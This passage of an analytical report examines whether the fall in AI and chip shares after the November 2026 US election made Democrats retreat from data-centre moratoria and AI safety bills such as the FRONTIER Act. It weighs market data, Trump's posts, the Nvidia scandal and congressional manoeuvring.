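The expected loss of capacity seems too small to explain the fall by itself. If a chipmaker's share price reflected fifteen years of equal profits, losing 30% of one year's profit to construction limits would reduce the company's value by 2%. But the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 12.2% on 5 November. Chipmakers also sell abroad, and customers who could not build in Texas might build in another state or wait.

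Investors could reasonably have feared a longer moratorium. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every other year. If its session in the first half of 2027 ends without passing the protections Hinojosa wants, and she does not call a special session, her moratorium could last until 2029. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, nonetheless told Reuters that the day's moves were "outsized".

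AI shares had been weak for a month before the election. The fall of 5 November left the Nasdaq in a correction, meaning 10% or more below its recent peak, so it must already have lost about 6% between its record on 6 October and election day. In *Trump erupts at 'dumocrats' after trillions of dollars incinerated in stock plunge*, Lepore quotes Jakub Rochlitz, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, as saying that "the first domino to fall" was disappointing growth figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in early October. Investors also doubted that the enormous spending on data centres would earn enough to justify share prices, and the election may have confirmed their doubts.

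Some of the day's losses had causes unrelated to politics. Qualcomm fell 9.5% after reporting weak sales of smartphone chips. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-centre projects by three neoclouds, which could have hurt their shares whatever the election result. Two of the three, IREN and Nebius, were among the day's biggest losers. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* suggests that other investors sold because the shares had just risen.

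Interest rates also became a concern. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September, and on 5 November the presidents of its Cleveland and Richmond banks hinted at more increases. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for profits many years away. Both effects hurt neoclouds. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high, also on 5 November.

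The scandal at Nvidia affected share prices more during the rest of November than on 5 November. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia then lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. Investors already knew about the New York Times report by election day, so it may have made them quicker to sell, but the resignation came a week after the 5 November fall and cannot have caused it.

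Commentators' explanations also conflicted. Some analysts attributed the rise on 4 November to the expectation that a divided government would make few sharp changes. The next day the fund manager Matthew Tuttle blamed the fall partly on "two years of nothing" from Washington. Expected inaction is a weak explanation for either move if it can account for both. The losses were concentrated among suppliers to data centres, so political fear was probably an important cause of the fall, but nobody has measured how much of the fall it caused.

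### How the White House used the fall

On 4 November Trump took credit for the rally, posting that Americans' 401(k) retirement accounts were "through the roof". The next day he wrote, "The Stock Market crashed today because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday", and added, "Your 401(k)s have, therefore, dropped," according to Hindustan Times' *‘Such a sad thing to watch’ Donald Trump points finger at Democrats*. Fiallo (2026), in *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*, reported that on 25 November he was still assigning blame for the falling market.

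These posts are a public version of the dependence argument, which is that voters will lose their savings if they elect people who will restrict AI. They show how an opponent can use a fall in AI shares against anyone who proposes a costly rule. They do not show that Trump opposed such rules because he feared a fall, since blaming the other party would have helped him whatever his reasons were.

Block expected voters to punish the government in office for a slump, and in November 2026 that government was Trump's. He needed voters to blame Democrats, who would not control Congress until January. If they do, Democrats will have more reason to avoid costly rules. If voters blame Republicans instead, Democrats in Congress can take more risks than a president could.

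A wish to protect share prices does not fully explain the administration's treatment of Nvidia. Trump and Vance pressed the company's directors to bring Huang back, and the board reinstated him by 23 November. They may have wanted to reassure investors, but Huang had also cultivated a close relationship with Trump. In the same weeks, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule could reduce Nvidia's sales when its shares were already falling. The department was being heavily criticised for how it enforced chip controls, and this political pressure evidently outweighed any concern it had about the market.

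### Whether Democrats retreated

On the day AI shares fell, Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to a RedState article attacking him, *Democrats Haven’t Taken Power Yet* (2026). He cited the previous days' ballot measures as proof that Americans wanted a moratorium. He had supported one for months, so his continued support after the fall is weak evidence of what a more cautious Democrat would do.

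On 17 November, after twelve days of weak markets, several House Democrats repeated the demand outside the Capitol. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which helps decide which bills reach the House floor, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Pingree on electricity prices and pollution, and McGovern on the dangers of AI.

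The Democratic Party as a whole has never been very keen on a national data-centre moratorium. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed one in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little support for the policy, and the committee was preparing to vote on other data-centre legislation. By November the moratorium bill had 20 co-sponsors in the House, fewer than a tenth of the number of Democrats in the next House. If the new leadership ignores the bill, the November fall in AI shares will be a poor explanation, because most Democrats already weren't supporting it when shares were rising.

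Hinojosa's position is the most important one, and she may have softened it slightly. After the election, the New York Times wrote that she and some other AI sceptics wanted projects to benefit their communities and did not want to stop them entirely. This is gentler than "a ban", but in October she had promised only to pause approvals until new laws passed, so any change may have been in emphasis.

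Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, drew the opposite conclusion from the economy's dependence on AI. In *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, published in The National Memo the week after the election, he argued that AI spending far exceeded plausible revenue and that a crash could do more damage than the dot-com bust. He argued that a pause of six months to a year might let revenue catch up, though he admitted it would mean fewer construction jobs. Democrats could use his argument to defend a moratorium on economic grounds. A politician who believes him could respond to greater dependence on AI by regulating construction more.

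On 9 November, two trading days after the fall, 73 senators voted to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the energy bill with protections for household electricity customers. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the bill also changes the federal permitting process, which could help companies build faster. A senator who wanted to protect the boom and one who was angry about electricity bills could both support it, so the vote does not show that the Senate was defying the market. The senators who voted also belonged to the outgoing Congress.

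Congress's pursuit of Nvidia is better evidence that legislators will accept market losses. Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding limits on chip exports to the year-end defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Legislators pressed on after Nvidia had lost a trillion dollars of value. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that its shares fell more than 3% on 2 December, when legislators rejected Huang's explanations. But an apparent spying scandal creates much stronger political pressure than a debate about safety plans, and export limits leave American data centres free to buy the chips.

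### The FRONTIER Act after the election

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of a safety bill that became tougher after the fall. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

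Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. She and Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It still barred states from adding new duties in the areas it covered.

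On 19 November, two weeks after the fall, Trahan published an outline of a new version. It uses "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. California, for example, could require audits even if Congress did not. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have disclosure and audit duties when they let AI build its successors largely on its own, a process called recursive self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast reported that Obernolte had not agreed to these changes and that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

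Trahan therefore did the opposite of what a frightened legislator would do. The obvious reason is the election. Her party would soon control the House, so she no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans. She had also faced months of complaints about preemption. The Commerce Secretary's power to suspend work on a dangerous model could be expensive, but it was already in the bill. Trahan's changes, which concern audits, reports and the survival of state laws, cost developers little. A legislator who feared for the boom could make them without misgivings, so her decision is evidence against a strong version of the dependence argument but weaker evidence against a modest one.

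Other bills planned for the new Congress vary much more in their likely effect on investment. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to stay able to shut down their systems, which would cost little unless the government used that ability. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, which could delay the most valuable new models for years. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53 and now a member-elect of the House, proposes independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers. If fear of losing investment matters in Congress, Khanna's bill should fare much worse than Wiener's, though Khanna's would also attract more opposition for other reasons.

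Democrats were meanwhile arguing about who would handle these bills. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer has promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration but has not said what he thinks of a joint committee. Legislation could be delayed if neither committee is created. So far, rivalry between chairs would explain such a delay better than a retreat caused by economic dependence, though the delay could be mistaken for one.

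Safety rules also gained some support in November, when more than two dozen House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills. Their aim of reducing AI's dangers without giving up American leadership does not commit them to any measure that would alarm investors.

### Why a month is too short

By 2 December the S&P 500 was 0.6% above its 5 November close and the Nasdaq was 1.5% above, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). Both were still about 4% below their 4 November levels. Chip shares did worse over the month, and on 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record after several days of recovery. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the steep drop in November to circular financing and Nvidia's leadership crisis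 as well as the election.

The partial recovery reduced the pressure on Democrats before they had to make any decision. Shares stabilised while Sanders, McGovern and Trahan held to their plans. Investors may have concluded that a national moratorium would not pass, or good news about orders may have mattered more to them. A politician who believed either explanation would have less reason to retreat than one who had watched only the trading on 5 November.

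Companies had not yet shown whether they would build less. Freedom Bunker cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for data-centre construction in 2027. A cut in construction would put jobs and growth at risk, which threatens politicians more than two days of falling share prices. Companies usually publish their spending plans for a new year with their results in January and February, and official growth figures for the quarter will also come later.

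The newly elected Democrats had another reason not to retreat in November. Many of them had just won by promising restrictions, and breaking that promise within a month would have been embarrassing. If they change their minds, they will more likely do it quietly in 2027 by letting a bill wait in committee or exempting projects under way, which nobody could have observed by early December.

Trump's veto will limit what even a longer record can show. An Axios photograph from 5 November shows a hat with the word "VETO" next to him in the Oval Office. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, Democrats would still need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They would also need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster before a bill even reached him. A Democrat can therefore vote for a national moratorium to please voters, knowing that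 it will almost certainly not stop construction. If Democratic leaders decline to bring the moratorium to a vote, their motive would also be unclear, because they may fear for the economy or may simply not want to spend weeks on a bill that Trump will reject.

State governors have no such protection. Hinojosa's moratorium could stop projects worth billions of dollars without Trump's consent, and Texans would know she was responsible for the lost construction jobs. If she imposes it while AI shares are falling and companies are threatening to leave, she will have accepted consequences that no Democrat in Congress has yet had to face. Exempting the largest projects after a private warning about jobs would be good evidence for the dependence argument, at least for data-centre rules.
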